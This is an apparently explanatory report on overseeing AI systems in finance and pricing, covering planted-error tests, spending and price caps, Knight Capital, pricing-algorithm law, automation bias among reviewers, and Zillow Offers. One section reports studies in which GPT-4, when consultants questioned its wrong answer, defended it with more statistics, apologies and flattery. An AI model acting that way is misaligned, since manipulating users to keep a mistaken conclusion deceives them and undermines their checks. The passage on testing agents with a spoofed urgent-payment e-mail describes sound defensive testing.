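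Planting known errors measures a checker's recall, the share of errors it catches. Someone other than the checker's owner puts 100 errors into a copy of the month's entries, so that none reaches the real books, and counts how many the checker flags. If true recall is 90%, chance typically moves the count by about 3 in either direction, so a drop to 60 can't be bad luck. The tester can also use recall to estimate how many real errors the checker missed. If it found 600 and its recall is 60%, there were about 1,000, so it missed about 400.

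The accuracy of this estimate depends on which errors the company plants. A checker may catch every easy error, such as a number typed with an extra zero, and still miss most of the errors that matter. The company should include mistakes that the first system has made, since the checker may be prone to the same ones. It should also delete some necessary entries to test whether the checker notices omissions, such as a missing write-down.

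COSO also wants every rule that silences alerts to have an expiry date. In October, coat sales may run below forecast for a few weeks because the weather is still mild, and an accountant may silence the coat alerts. If that rule has no expiry date and nobody removes it, the checker will run every night in January but report nothing about coats.

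## Limiting what the AI may decide

A 5,000-dollar limit on a bank account can still stop a wrong payment if somebody has turned off the software that checks payments. Some lawyers, legislators and finance specialists trust such limits more than anything a company does afterwards. They think a company should set the limits before the AI system starts work and should not delegate a decision that it has no practical way of checking.

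When California legislators were considering an early version of a bill on pricing software, an analysis for the Assembly gave them a reason to act in advance. Price-fixing through an algorithm is harder to detect than an agreement competitors make in person, and harder still to prove in court. It is usually easier for an investigator to find out which data a program reads than why its prices rose.

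### Governing agents like employees

Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, want companies to adapt their rules for employees to AI agents. They distinguish access from authority. The coat retailer's purchasing agent may need access to every supplier's records to compare prices, but have authority to order from only twenty of them. Most employees know without a reminder that they may not use every system they can open. An agent might not apply that distinction, so the lawyers would back up its written instructions with technical safeguards. An agent whose prompt says "never spend more than 5,000 dollars" can still spend more unless the payment software rejects larger amounts. PYMNTS also lists transaction caps and instant revocation of permissions among the safeguards finance chiefs need.

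The lawyers would also test powerful agents regularly, including by trying to trick them. The retailer could send its agent an e-mail that seems to come from the finance chief and asks for an urgent payment to a new account. If the agent pays, the company can narrow its permissions, retrain it, suspend it or retire it. The threat of dismissal prevents some misconduct by employees, but a company can't count on it to deter an agent, so it has to rely more on permissions. The lawyers concede that no controls rule out misconduct, and that tight controls make an agent less useful.

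### Limits for the coats

The retailer could let the system change a price by at most 10% a week. If a misplaced decimal point then turned 75 dollars into 7.50, the shops would charge 67.50. Without the cap, 3,000 customers might buy a coat at 7.50 before anyone noticed, which would cost the retailer 142,500 dollars compared with selling those coats at 55. Purchases need a cap per order and another per week, because an agent with only a per-order cap could split an order for 90,000 dollars into two of 45,000.

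The retailer could also forbid certain inputs, especially rivals' confidential data, such as their stock levels or planned discounts. It can enforce this by giving the program access only to approved data sources and keeping a list of them, which an auditor can read in minutes. But an approved source may reveal forbidden data. If a coat manufacturer shares its delivery schedule for all its customers, the program can estimate the rivals' stock from it.

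Some companies let an agent take only actions that they can undo. The shops can change a price tag tomorrow, but they can't undo today's coat sales. A company can make more actions reversible by delaying them, for example by making an order to a supplier final only after 24 hours. Alex Levine, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT-Online that a company's first finance agent should do low-risk work in which errors are visible and reversible, and should stay away from regulatory reporting. The coat valuation would fail his test because a missing write-down is not visible, even though an accountant can easily correct it before the company publishes its accounts.

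A new system could start in 5 of the retailer's 100 shops. The price of 75 dollars costs the retailer about 10,000 dollars a week if all the shops charge it, but only about 500 if just those five do, and the other 95 provide a comparison. The trial has to take place under the conditions in which the price will be used, because a trial in five shops in October can't show what customers will pay in January.

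Automatic suspension stops the system when losses reach a set amount. The forecast implies that coats will bring in 10,000 dollars a day after selling costs, while the shops actually take 4,000. If the retailer suspends the system once it is 30,000 dollars behind, the suspension comes after five days. The retailer must then have somewhere to go. If the software simply freezes all prices, the shops will continue to charge 75 dollars. It would be better to return to the shopkeeper's discount rule, or to have the head of the coat department set the price that day. The final loss will also exceed the limit by roughly

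loss per minute × minutes until the system stops

which is trivial for coats but can be enormous in a stock market.

Finally, the retailer can reserve some judgments for people, such as those about the season's pricing goal, any sale below cost and the write-down. Some supporters of this limit argue that AI cannot make ethical accounting decisions.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. Its software followed rules written by people and learned nothing from data, so it was not AI. But like an AI agent, it could act far faster than anyone could react, and the limits that might have stopped it were missing or not connected to anything. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

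Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

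In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

On 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails began at about 8:01 in the morning, and the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them.

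Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter and so kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

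Knight's technicians searched for the fault while the orders continued. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so they began sending excess orders too.

Knight did have limits and checks, but none of them stopped the orders.

| Limit or check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Release to a few servers at a time | Nobody confirmed that all eight had the new code, and the programme that exposed the fault began only on 1 August |
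| Checks on customers' orders | They came before the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving it with those entering |
| Cap on prices more than 9.5% away from the best quote | It did not cover orders received before the opening, such as the 212 |
| Limit of 2 million dollars on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Knight had not linked it to any automatic stop |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | It sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |

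If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they passed 2 million dollars in less than a second. Knight also used the account for other purposes, so a stop at that amount might have interrupted normal business. A stop at 100 million dollars would still have triggered after about 40 seconds, when Knight would have lost roughly 7 million dollars at the same rate of loss. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because it already had one that shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they exceeded their loss limits.

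Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly 7.5 million dollars after a trading desk used test data by mistake. It corrected that system without considering whether others could send erroneous orders. Since 2011 American brokers have had to block orders that would take them over preset financial limits. Knight paid 12 million dollars in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under this rule.

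Where a limit is applied matters as much as its size. Knight's checks on customers' orders could not catch a fault that arose later, in the router. The coat retailer should likewise check both the price the forecasting system proposes and the price the customer will pay after any discount codes.

### The law on pricing software

Most of the American cases concern rents. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued it for training and running the software on confidential data from competing landlords, such as new leases and expected occupancy. The department filed a settlement in November 2025 that did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing. Dixon (2026) reported on 19 May, in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, that a federal judge had approved it.

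The settlement mostly restricts the data that RealPage's software may use. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software generally may not use competing landlords' nonpublic data to calculate a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in effect. It must also let landlords reject a recommendation. A monitor chosen by the department will check compliance for three years, which may be extended by 18 months. The settlement lasts seven years unless the department ends it after four.

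RealPage had already built limits, which it called guardrails, into its software, and the Justice Department considered some of them part of the harm. The software derived a price floor and a price ceiling from competitors' data. It never recommended a rent below the floor but sometimes recommended one above the ceiling. RealPage must now allow the same percentage in both directions, and each landlord chooses that percentage.

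California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It covers any pricing method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, and this includes public data (Alston & Bird, 2025). The law prohibits using such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing someone to adopt the price the method recommends. Legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban nonpublic competitor data outright, as Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) explains. However, they made it easier to sue by no longer requiring plaintiffs to allege facts that rule out independent decisions by the companies.

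Under the interpretation in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, the law doesn't affect the coat retailer if it builds its own forecast. A forecast rented from a supplier may well count as a common pricing algorithm if other clothing chains also use it and it draws on their prices.

New York went further by forbidding landlords to set rents knowingly or recklessly on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". On 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the state's attorney general from enforcing this provision because it did not distinguish between public and nonpublic data. Frankfurt Kurnit's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) reports that she treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the American constitution protects, and called her decision a "close call". Lowenstein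 Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) adds that a separate ban on helping landlords to collude, for instance by licensing such software, remains in force, and that private plaintiffs can still sue landlords. On 14 October the attorney general asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request two weeks later. New Jersey's own law on rent software takes effect on 1 July 2027.

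Two other developments in 2026 matter to companies outside housing. On 6 July the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge that would limit even the pricing tools the company builds itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*. The law firm also describes a growing disagreement between two federal appeals courts over when users of shared pricing software are liable. One of the courts revived claims against Atlantic City casino hotels.

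Companies also face claims from customers. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that on 15 October a judge approved payments of 359.9 million dollars to renters by 41 landlords and managers, who deny breaking the law. In New Jersey's own case, a judge let the claims proceed against most of the landlords because they had allegedly left their pricing decisions largely to RealPage, according to *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* (Koenig, 2026). A landlord that can show its staff regularly rejected RealPage's recommendations would presumably be in a better position.

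### What limits cost and what they miss

Every limit sometimes blocks a good decision. Suppose that after two weeks of poor sales the system correctly calculates that the coat price should drop from 75 to 55 dollars. With a cap of 10% a week, the price falls to 67.50, then 60.75, and reaches 55 only in the third week. If sales rise evenly as the price falls, and leftover coats still bring in 20 dollars each after costs, the delay costs about 4,000 dollars. The cap is worth that cost if the chance of an error like the 7.50-dollar price is above 3%.

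Forbidding the system to sell below cost is a less worthwhile limit, though many retailers would find it natural. The coats would then have to sell for at least 65 dollars, to cover the 60 that the retailer paid for each and 5 in selling costs. On the same assumptions, the retailer would end the winter with 480,000 dollars at that price, compared with 500,000 at a price of 55. The retailer would do better to let the system propose a price below cost, have a person decide, and widen the limits with experience.

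Small permitted steps can also add up. With a cap of c per week, a price p can fall to

p × (1 − c)^n

after n weeks. At 10% a week, the coats could drop from 75 dollars to 26 in ten weeks without ever breaking the rule. A limit on the total change since the start of the season would prevent this. For the purchasing system that pays 2 dollars too much for each part, a budget is little help. If the parts cost about 100 dollars each, the overpayment on 50,000 of them is 2% of the total, and few companies set budgets that tightly. The company would have to limit the average gap from the market price instead.

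The hardest cases are strategies that comply with every limit but still do harm. The coat price of 75 dollars complies with a cap on price changes because it stays the same, and the system can arrive at it without confidential data. Critics of the RealPage settlement make a similar point about rents, and one told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. Some researchers have found that pricing algorithms can reach high prices without secretly exchanging data.

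Defenders of limits can answer that automatic suspension responds to the loss, whatever its cause. It would stop the coat system from setting the price after five days, even though nobody had foreseen its mistake. But suspension is itself a form of monitoring, because it depends on comparing forecasts with results, and it works only if the results arrive quickly. The bank that lends to 1,000 people who depend on one car plant may see no unusual defaults until the plant closes.

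A simple limit on the loans might work better than a sophisticated one. The bank could cap the number of loans in any one district at 200 without knowing which employers supply which plant. If all 1,000 loans would otherwise have gone to people living near the plant, its closure would threaten 200 loans instead of 1,000. In an ordinary year the cap would cost money, because about 98% of the applicants the bank turned away would have repaid.

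## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

A cap on loans or price changes doesn't restrict most decisions, and companies usually rely on a person to notice the bad ones. That person can fail by accepting a wrong figure or by rejecting a right one. The first failure often comes from automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to discount a computer's advice more than the same advice from a person. Experimenters have found both tendencies, including among experienced professionals.

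### Consultants with a wrong answer in front of them

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and his co-authors, describes a 2023 experiment with 758 employees of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). In one part, 373 consultants used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders to tell the head of an invented company which of its brands had the most room to grow. The spreadsheet looked complete, but remarks in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers chose the case because GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got it wrong when simply given all the material.

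| Group | Consultants | Right answer | Average time | Coherence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and advice on writing prompts | 125 | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner but were wrong two to three times as often as those without it. The group with the extra advice did worst, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. The last column shows scores from graders who didn't know the right brand and judged only how well each consultant argued. Even among the wrong answers, those written with GPT-4 scored about 1.5 points higher than those written without it. A manager who judged the memos by their reasoning would therefore have trusted some of the wrong ones more.

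Still, most of the consultants with GPT-4 found the right brand. They had the interviews in front of them and about half an hour for one decision, whereas the accountant with 3,000 products has 19 seconds for each. The experiment also covers only one case on which the AI failed. On 18 other tasks, which the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well, consultants who used it were about 25% faster and graders rated their answers about a third higher. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's own think tank, adds that people can make good AI output worse by trying to improve it. GPT-4 is long out of date and a current model may well solve the brand case, so the result is now mainly evidence of what skilled people do with a wrong answer that reads well.

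More accurate AI may even make people worse at reviewing it. One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs*, written by one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, describes another Dell'Acqua experiment, in which recruiters who used high-quality AI became careless and less skilled in their own judgment.

### Asking the AI whether it is sure

Steven Randazzo and his co-authors studied how GPT-4 responded when consultants questioned its answer to the same kind of brand case. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, they logged 4,339 prompts and looked at 72 consultants who had tried to validate the output. When a consultant asked for justification, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support its first answer. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies and flattery but kept the conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly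 language.

Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that the study included 244 consultants, the same number of people as worked on the brand case with GPT-4 in Dell'Acqua's experiment. If they are the same people, fewer than a third tried to check the answer, which is at least as worrying as GPT-4's replies.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, is unimpressed by the study. He points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023, doubts that the case has one correct answer, and says he might also defend his approach against a professor. His doubt about the correct answer applies to Dell'Acqua's experiment too. The logs also can't show how many consultants would have found the right brand if GPT-4 had answered neutrally, because no group used a neutral version.

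Regardless, asking a system whether its answer is right produces more text from the same source. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, as the accountant does by looking up January's coat sales. They also recommend using separate AI judges, but these may make the same mistakes as the first system.

### Auditors who discount the machine

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite failure among auditors. The details here come from an earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*. The 170 participants worked for the four largest audit firms and had about four years of experience. Each played the lead auditor of an invented bank that had to estimate its loan losses. The estimate depended on the value of the property that borrowers had pledged, which the bank valued more highly than the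 audit firm did. By the audit firm's figures, the bank's profit was 28 million dollars too high, but the bank's managers preferred to change nothing.

Every auditor received the same contrary evidence from their own firm. Some read that the firm's human specialists had produced it, and others that the firm's AI system had. The researchers also varied the bank's method, which either applied detailed market data uniformly to all the property or relied on loan officers' judgment. The auditors then proposed a correction to the bank's profit.

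| Average correction, million dollars | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bank applied market data uniformly | 19.8 | 11.2 |
| Bank relied on loan officers' judgment | 22.1 | 19.9 |

With the uniform method, auditors cut the correction by more than two fifths when the evidence came from AI. With the looser method, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The uniform method wasn't safer, because the bank could still choose which price indices to use and had left out the least favourable of three.

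The evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. The researchers excluded 29 people who had misremembered the source of the evidence or the bank's method. When these people were included, the combined effect of source and method was no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of participants had ever used AI in an audit, and auditors who now use it every week might react differently.

The coat forecast uses a uniform method, since it processes every product in the same way. If the auditor's own AI values the coats at 55 dollars, the auditor may give that figure too little weight and accept the retailer's 75.

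People's reliance on advice also seems to depend on the kind of decision. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla found in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that a good but imperfect record increased reliance on a human adviser more than reliance on an algorithm. The gap was wider for reporting decisions, such as valuing stock, than for operating decisions, such as setting a price. After a few mistakes, a retailer's shops could therefore still follow the forecast while its accountants ignore it.

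Some auditors may also discount AI advice to protect their self-respect. Gies College of Business (2026), at the University of Illinois, reports on two experiments in which auditors who felt that their AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted good advice based on AI. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes experiments in which highly experienced auditors ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest skills. The auditors who know most about stock valuation may therefore be quick to dismiss a correct alert. Auditors may resist an alert even more if it accuses somebody, judging by the finding in the title of *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025).

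### Reviewers of drafts and routine entries

Checking thousands of entries is more like reading drafts than solving a business case. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors reviewing them caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they caught omissions about as often as false statements.

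*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested AI judges on clinical notes and found that they were worse at noticing omissions than false statements. Five kinds of remedy failed to fix this. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But a missing write-down is an omission, and a person may be a better second reader for that kind of error than another language model, even if she isn't a very good one.

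Reviewers also miss mistakes that people make. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted in a paper. If a company's accountants miss most AI errors, they may not have caught most of each other's errors in the past either.

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from research by Choi and Xie, summarised by Stanford GSB, on accountants who use AI at work. Senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped. Junior staff more often accepted its output, even when the system had flagged it as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also make too little use of good suggestions. Senior accountants may handle different clients and entries than junior staff, which makes it hard to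 tell how much of the gap comes from experience.

### Why reviewers fail in both directions

Agreeing with an AI takes much less effort than reviewing its work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction required extra work. People who thought well of AI also corrected less, though this is a correlation, and they may have differed in other ways. An accountant can approve the coat valuation with one click, but to change it she may have to attach evidence and write an explanation. Her company could make approving a valuation take as much work as changing it.

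*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that automation bias produces: people follow wrong advice, and they overlook problems that the system did not flag. With the coats, the accountant might accept the 75 dollars on the screen, or she might never open the coat line because the system has flagged only gloves and boots.

Part of the problem is that when errors are rare, even a perfectly rational reviewer can find that most of her doubts are unfounded. Suppose 30 of 3,000 entries are wrong, and a good reviewer doubts about 60% of the wrong entries and about 5% of the correct ones. She then doubts 18 wrong entries and about 149 correct ones, so when she investigates, she finds that the system was correct about 90% of the time. After a few weeks she may reasonably stop investigating, and then she misses those 18 errors as well as the 12 she never doubted.

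If she acts on every doubt instead, she spoils 149 correct entries and fixes 18 wrong ones. Algorithm aversion makes reviewers more likely to do this. Some researchers think people expect computers to be perfect, so one visible mistake reduces their trust in a computer more than it would reduce their trust in a colleague.

### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks such as writing tended to show gains. The combination usually outperformed both people and AI when people were the better of the two, but adding people usually made the result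 worse when the AI was better.

Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 entries right. Its reviewer corrects 10 of the 50 errors but wrongly changes 38 of the correct entries, which is only 4% of them. The company ends up with 922 correct entries, 28 fewer than before the review.

These experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so nearly all the AI in them predates current models. With better AI, people would make results worse on more tasks, unless they have information that the AI lacks. The head of the coat department has such information if she knows about a rival's closing sale, but a clerk who rereads the same invoice as the system does not.

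### Changes that researchers have tested

People over-rely on AI less when they decide before seeing its answer, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. The accountant could look at January's sales and the rivals' prices, write down 55 dollars, and only then open the forecast. A difference of 20 dollars would be hard to overlook. But this takes time, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory checking can become a formality or strengthen a user's attachment to a mistaken first view. An accountant who wrote down 75 from memory might dismiss a system that correctly proposed 55. The paper proposes a protocol that builds on the earlier research, but its effect on accountants is still untested.

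*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance. They can also reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation such as "The model forecasts strong demand for premium outerwear" may reassure the accountant while giving her nothing to check. If it instead reads "The model forecasts 1,000 sales a week, and last week's sales were 400", she can check it in five seconds.

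*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment, much older than today's AI, in which volunteers did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from trusting the aid. A company that wants this effect should probably tell the accountant in advance that somebody will ask how she checked the coats. It's less clear whether asking about her method works better than asking about her results, because the experiment didn't compare the two. But the results of valuations may take months and can be good by luck, so the company has little choice but to ask about method.

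Planted errors help because people get worse at finding things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and other colleagues later reduced the misses with short bursts of pictures in which targets were common and volunteers got immediate feedback. A finance team could begin each review session with 20 practice entries, ten of them wrong, and show the answers straight away, though nobody seems to have shown that the method works for ledgers as well as pictures.

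### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). The policies typically assume that officials can tell when to follow an algorithm and when to override it, but the experimental evidence suggests that they mostly can't. Green argues that the policies create a false sense of security, make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, and shift the blame to front-line staff.

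His alternative has two stages. An agency first has to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that the kind of human oversight it proposes works. The public or its representatives then review that justification before the agency may go ahead.

One reply is that people fail under bad conditions, which a company can change. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight easily fails and is sometimes beyond human ability, but they treat its success as a matter of design, including time, training, information and authority. The BCG experiment gives this reply some support, because people with the full evidence and half an hour still mostly found the right answer. The doctors' results support it less, since they were qualified and missed most of the planted errors.

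Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three possible goals of oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and having people and the system together do better than either alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors tested the third, which is the most demanding. A reviewer who falls short of that goal can still be worth having if she catches enough expensive errors and spoils few correct entries. Green could rightly answer that a company doesn't know whether it has such a reviewer if it hasn't measured how many errors she catches and how many correct entries she spoils.

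His demand for evidence is easier to satisfy in a finance department than in a government office. The company can test its reviewers with planted errors, just as it would test a software checker. If they catch 80 of 200, their detection rate is 40%, give or take about 7 points. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, or the test will overstate how many real errors the reviewers catch.

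The rest of Green's critique matters less for the retailer's coat prices, because no citizen loses a benefit when a coat is overpriced. It matters a great deal for the bank's loan applicants. European law requires companies to make overseers aware of automation bias, on the assumption that awareness helps.

### How much companies actually check

In a survey by the careers site Resume Now, 35% of American workers said they rarely or only occasionally check AI output before using it, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey*. The survey covered workers in general, and accountants may be more careful. The figure may also be too low, because people who skip checks have a reason not to admit it.

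Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports a survey by Workiva, which sells financial reporting software. In the survey, 84% of executives in finance, audit and sustainability were somewhat or very confident that AI output in an annual report would be accurate even without human review. Yet 26% said that internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or outsiders. The 26% is a share of executives, so it doesn't show how often errors get through, and Workiva benefits if companies worry about them. Accountants appear less confident. In research for the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland, 72% of accounting professionals feared that generative AI could make errors or reach wrong decisions (ICAS, 2026).

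None of these surveys measured what share of AI-prepared entries a person read, or how long they spent reading them. A company can get both numbers from its own software, which normally records when somebody opened an entry and when they approved it. If the median time between the two is four seconds, people are approving entries with hardly any review.

### When review pays

Alyona Mysko's warning to The Daily Upside about checking every line can be put in dollars. Suppose AI prepares 3,000 entries, 1% of them are wrong, and each wrong entry costs the company 500 dollars. The 30 errors cost 15,000 dollars. If review costs 2 dollars per entry, which buys two minutes at 60 dollars an hour, reviewing everything costs 6,000. It pays only if the reviewers catch more than 6,000/15,000, or 40%, of the errors. In general, the share they must catch is

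cost of reviewing one entry / (share of entries that are wrong × cost of one error)

If reviewers caught a quarter to a third of the errors, as the doctors in Biro's experiment did, review would save between 3,750 and 5,000 dollars, which is less than it costs. The break-even point also changes as the AI improves.

| Share of entries wrong | Cost of the errors | Share that reviewers must catch |
|---|---|---|
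| 5% | 75,000 dollars | 8% |
| 2% | 30,000 dollars | 20% |
| 1% | 15,000 dollars | 40% |
| 0.4% | 6,000 dollars | 100% |

Below an error rate of 0.4%, even a perfect reviewer costs more than she saves. If rarer errors are also harder to notice, as in Wolfe's experiment, the break-even rate is higher than 0.4%.

The formula leaves out the correct entries that reviewers wrongly change. A team that catches 60% of the errors saves 9,000 dollars, or 3,000 after its own cost. If it also wrongly changes six of the 2,970 correct entries (0.2%), at 500 dollars each, the net saving falls to zero.

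Reviewing fewer entries can therefore save more money. Suppose software picks out 300 entries that contain 24 of the 30 errors, and reviewers spend ten minutes on each entry instead of two, at a total cost of 3,000 dollars. If the extra time lets them catch 70% of the 24 errors, they save 8,400 dollars, or 5,400 after the cost of the review, even though nobody has looked at the other 2,700 entries. The result depends on which entries the software picks, and it can easily miss a product with a write-down of zero.

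The average cost of 500 dollars also doesn't show which entries are clearly worth reviewing. If the coat valuation has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and an error would cost the retailer 10,000 dollars in corrections, audit fees and coats sold at the wrong price, the expected loss is 1,000 dollars. An hour of the accountant's time costs 60 dollars, so an hour's review pays for itself if she has more than a 6% chance of catching the error.

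## Do results reveal a bad strategy in time?

If the accountant misses the wrong coat price, poor sales can still reveal it in the first week of January. Few strategies give such quick feedback. Some do damage for months before the results arrive, if they arrive at all. Profit, which companies watch most closely, can also rise because a strategy harms somebody else.

### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, publishes computer estimates of what houses are worth. In 2018 it began buying houses through a service called Zillow Offers, making light repairs and trying to resell them quickly for more. At first, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, Zillow hired local estate agents to price each house and compared their figure with the software's. Property experts at its headquarters then vetted the offer. Zillow later cut back both checks to save money and send out offers faster.

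Early in 2021 house prices rose faster than Zillow's models had forecast, so its offers were low and it bought fewer houses than it wanted. In the second quarter the company raised its offers, a person familiar with the decision told Fortune (2022). Redfin, a competitor, had started making more cautious offers in March. But Zillow was confident because its house-buying had helped it to a record profit of 52 million dollars in the first quarter, Fortune reports. Blake (2021) describes a house in Arizona that an estate agent listed in May for 342,000 dollars. After 25 days without a buyer, he was discussing a lower price with the owner when Zillow offered 406,000.

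Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter, more than twice as many as in the second, but sold only 3,032 (both figures from Michigan Public, 2021). In mid-October it stopped making offers for the rest of the year and blamed shortages of labour and supplies. By then it was already listing houses for less than it had paid, as KeyBanc analysts found in two-thirds of the listings they examined. On 1 November, news broke that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 houses to investors for roughly $2.8 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). The next day it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut a quarter of its staff.

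In its third-quarter results, Zillow (2021) wrote down its houses by about 304 million dollars because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. The coat retailer should have made the same kind of write-down. Zillow expected another 240 to 265 million dollars of losses in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had not yet bought. The part of the company that included Zillow Offers lost 422 million dollars before tax in the third quarter, compared with 118 million in the first half of the year.

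### Buying before the results arrive

A company can estimate how much it will lose before it learns of a mistake:

purchases per day × days until the results arrive × loss per purchase

Zillow bought about 105 houses a day in the third quarter. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the houses it sold in October had taken a median of 84 days to resell, up from about 50 in March. At those rates, Zillow bought about 8,800 more houses before half of any one day's purchases had sold. The magazine puts the write-down at about 30,000 dollars a house, or roughly 265 million dollars for those 8,800 houses. If resale had still taken 50 days, the total would have been about 158 million. The coat retailer gets its results within a week and loses about 10,000 dollars in that time.

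Early results can also make a strategy look better than it is. The houses that sell quickly tend to be the ones the company bought at a sensible price, while those it overpaid for are still unsold. A rising market hides overpayment too. Suppose Zillow pays 400,000 dollars for a house worth 390,000. If local prices rise 5% before it resells, it gets 409,500 and records a gain of 9,500 before costs. If prices stay level, it loses 10,000. Zillow overpaid by the same amount in both cases, so a company should subtract the market's rise before it credits its pricing software with the profit.

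Zillow had an earlier signal than resale prices. An anonymous employee quoted by Inman (2021) said the company was buying 74% of the houses whose owners asked for an offer, though executives wanted 50% to 60%. Owners know their houses and are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Imagine 100 houses worth 400,000 dollars each, with half the offers 7% too high and half 7% too low. The average offer is right, so a test of the software on all 100 houses would find no bias. But if only the owners with high offers accept, the company overpays by 28,000 dollars on every house it buys.

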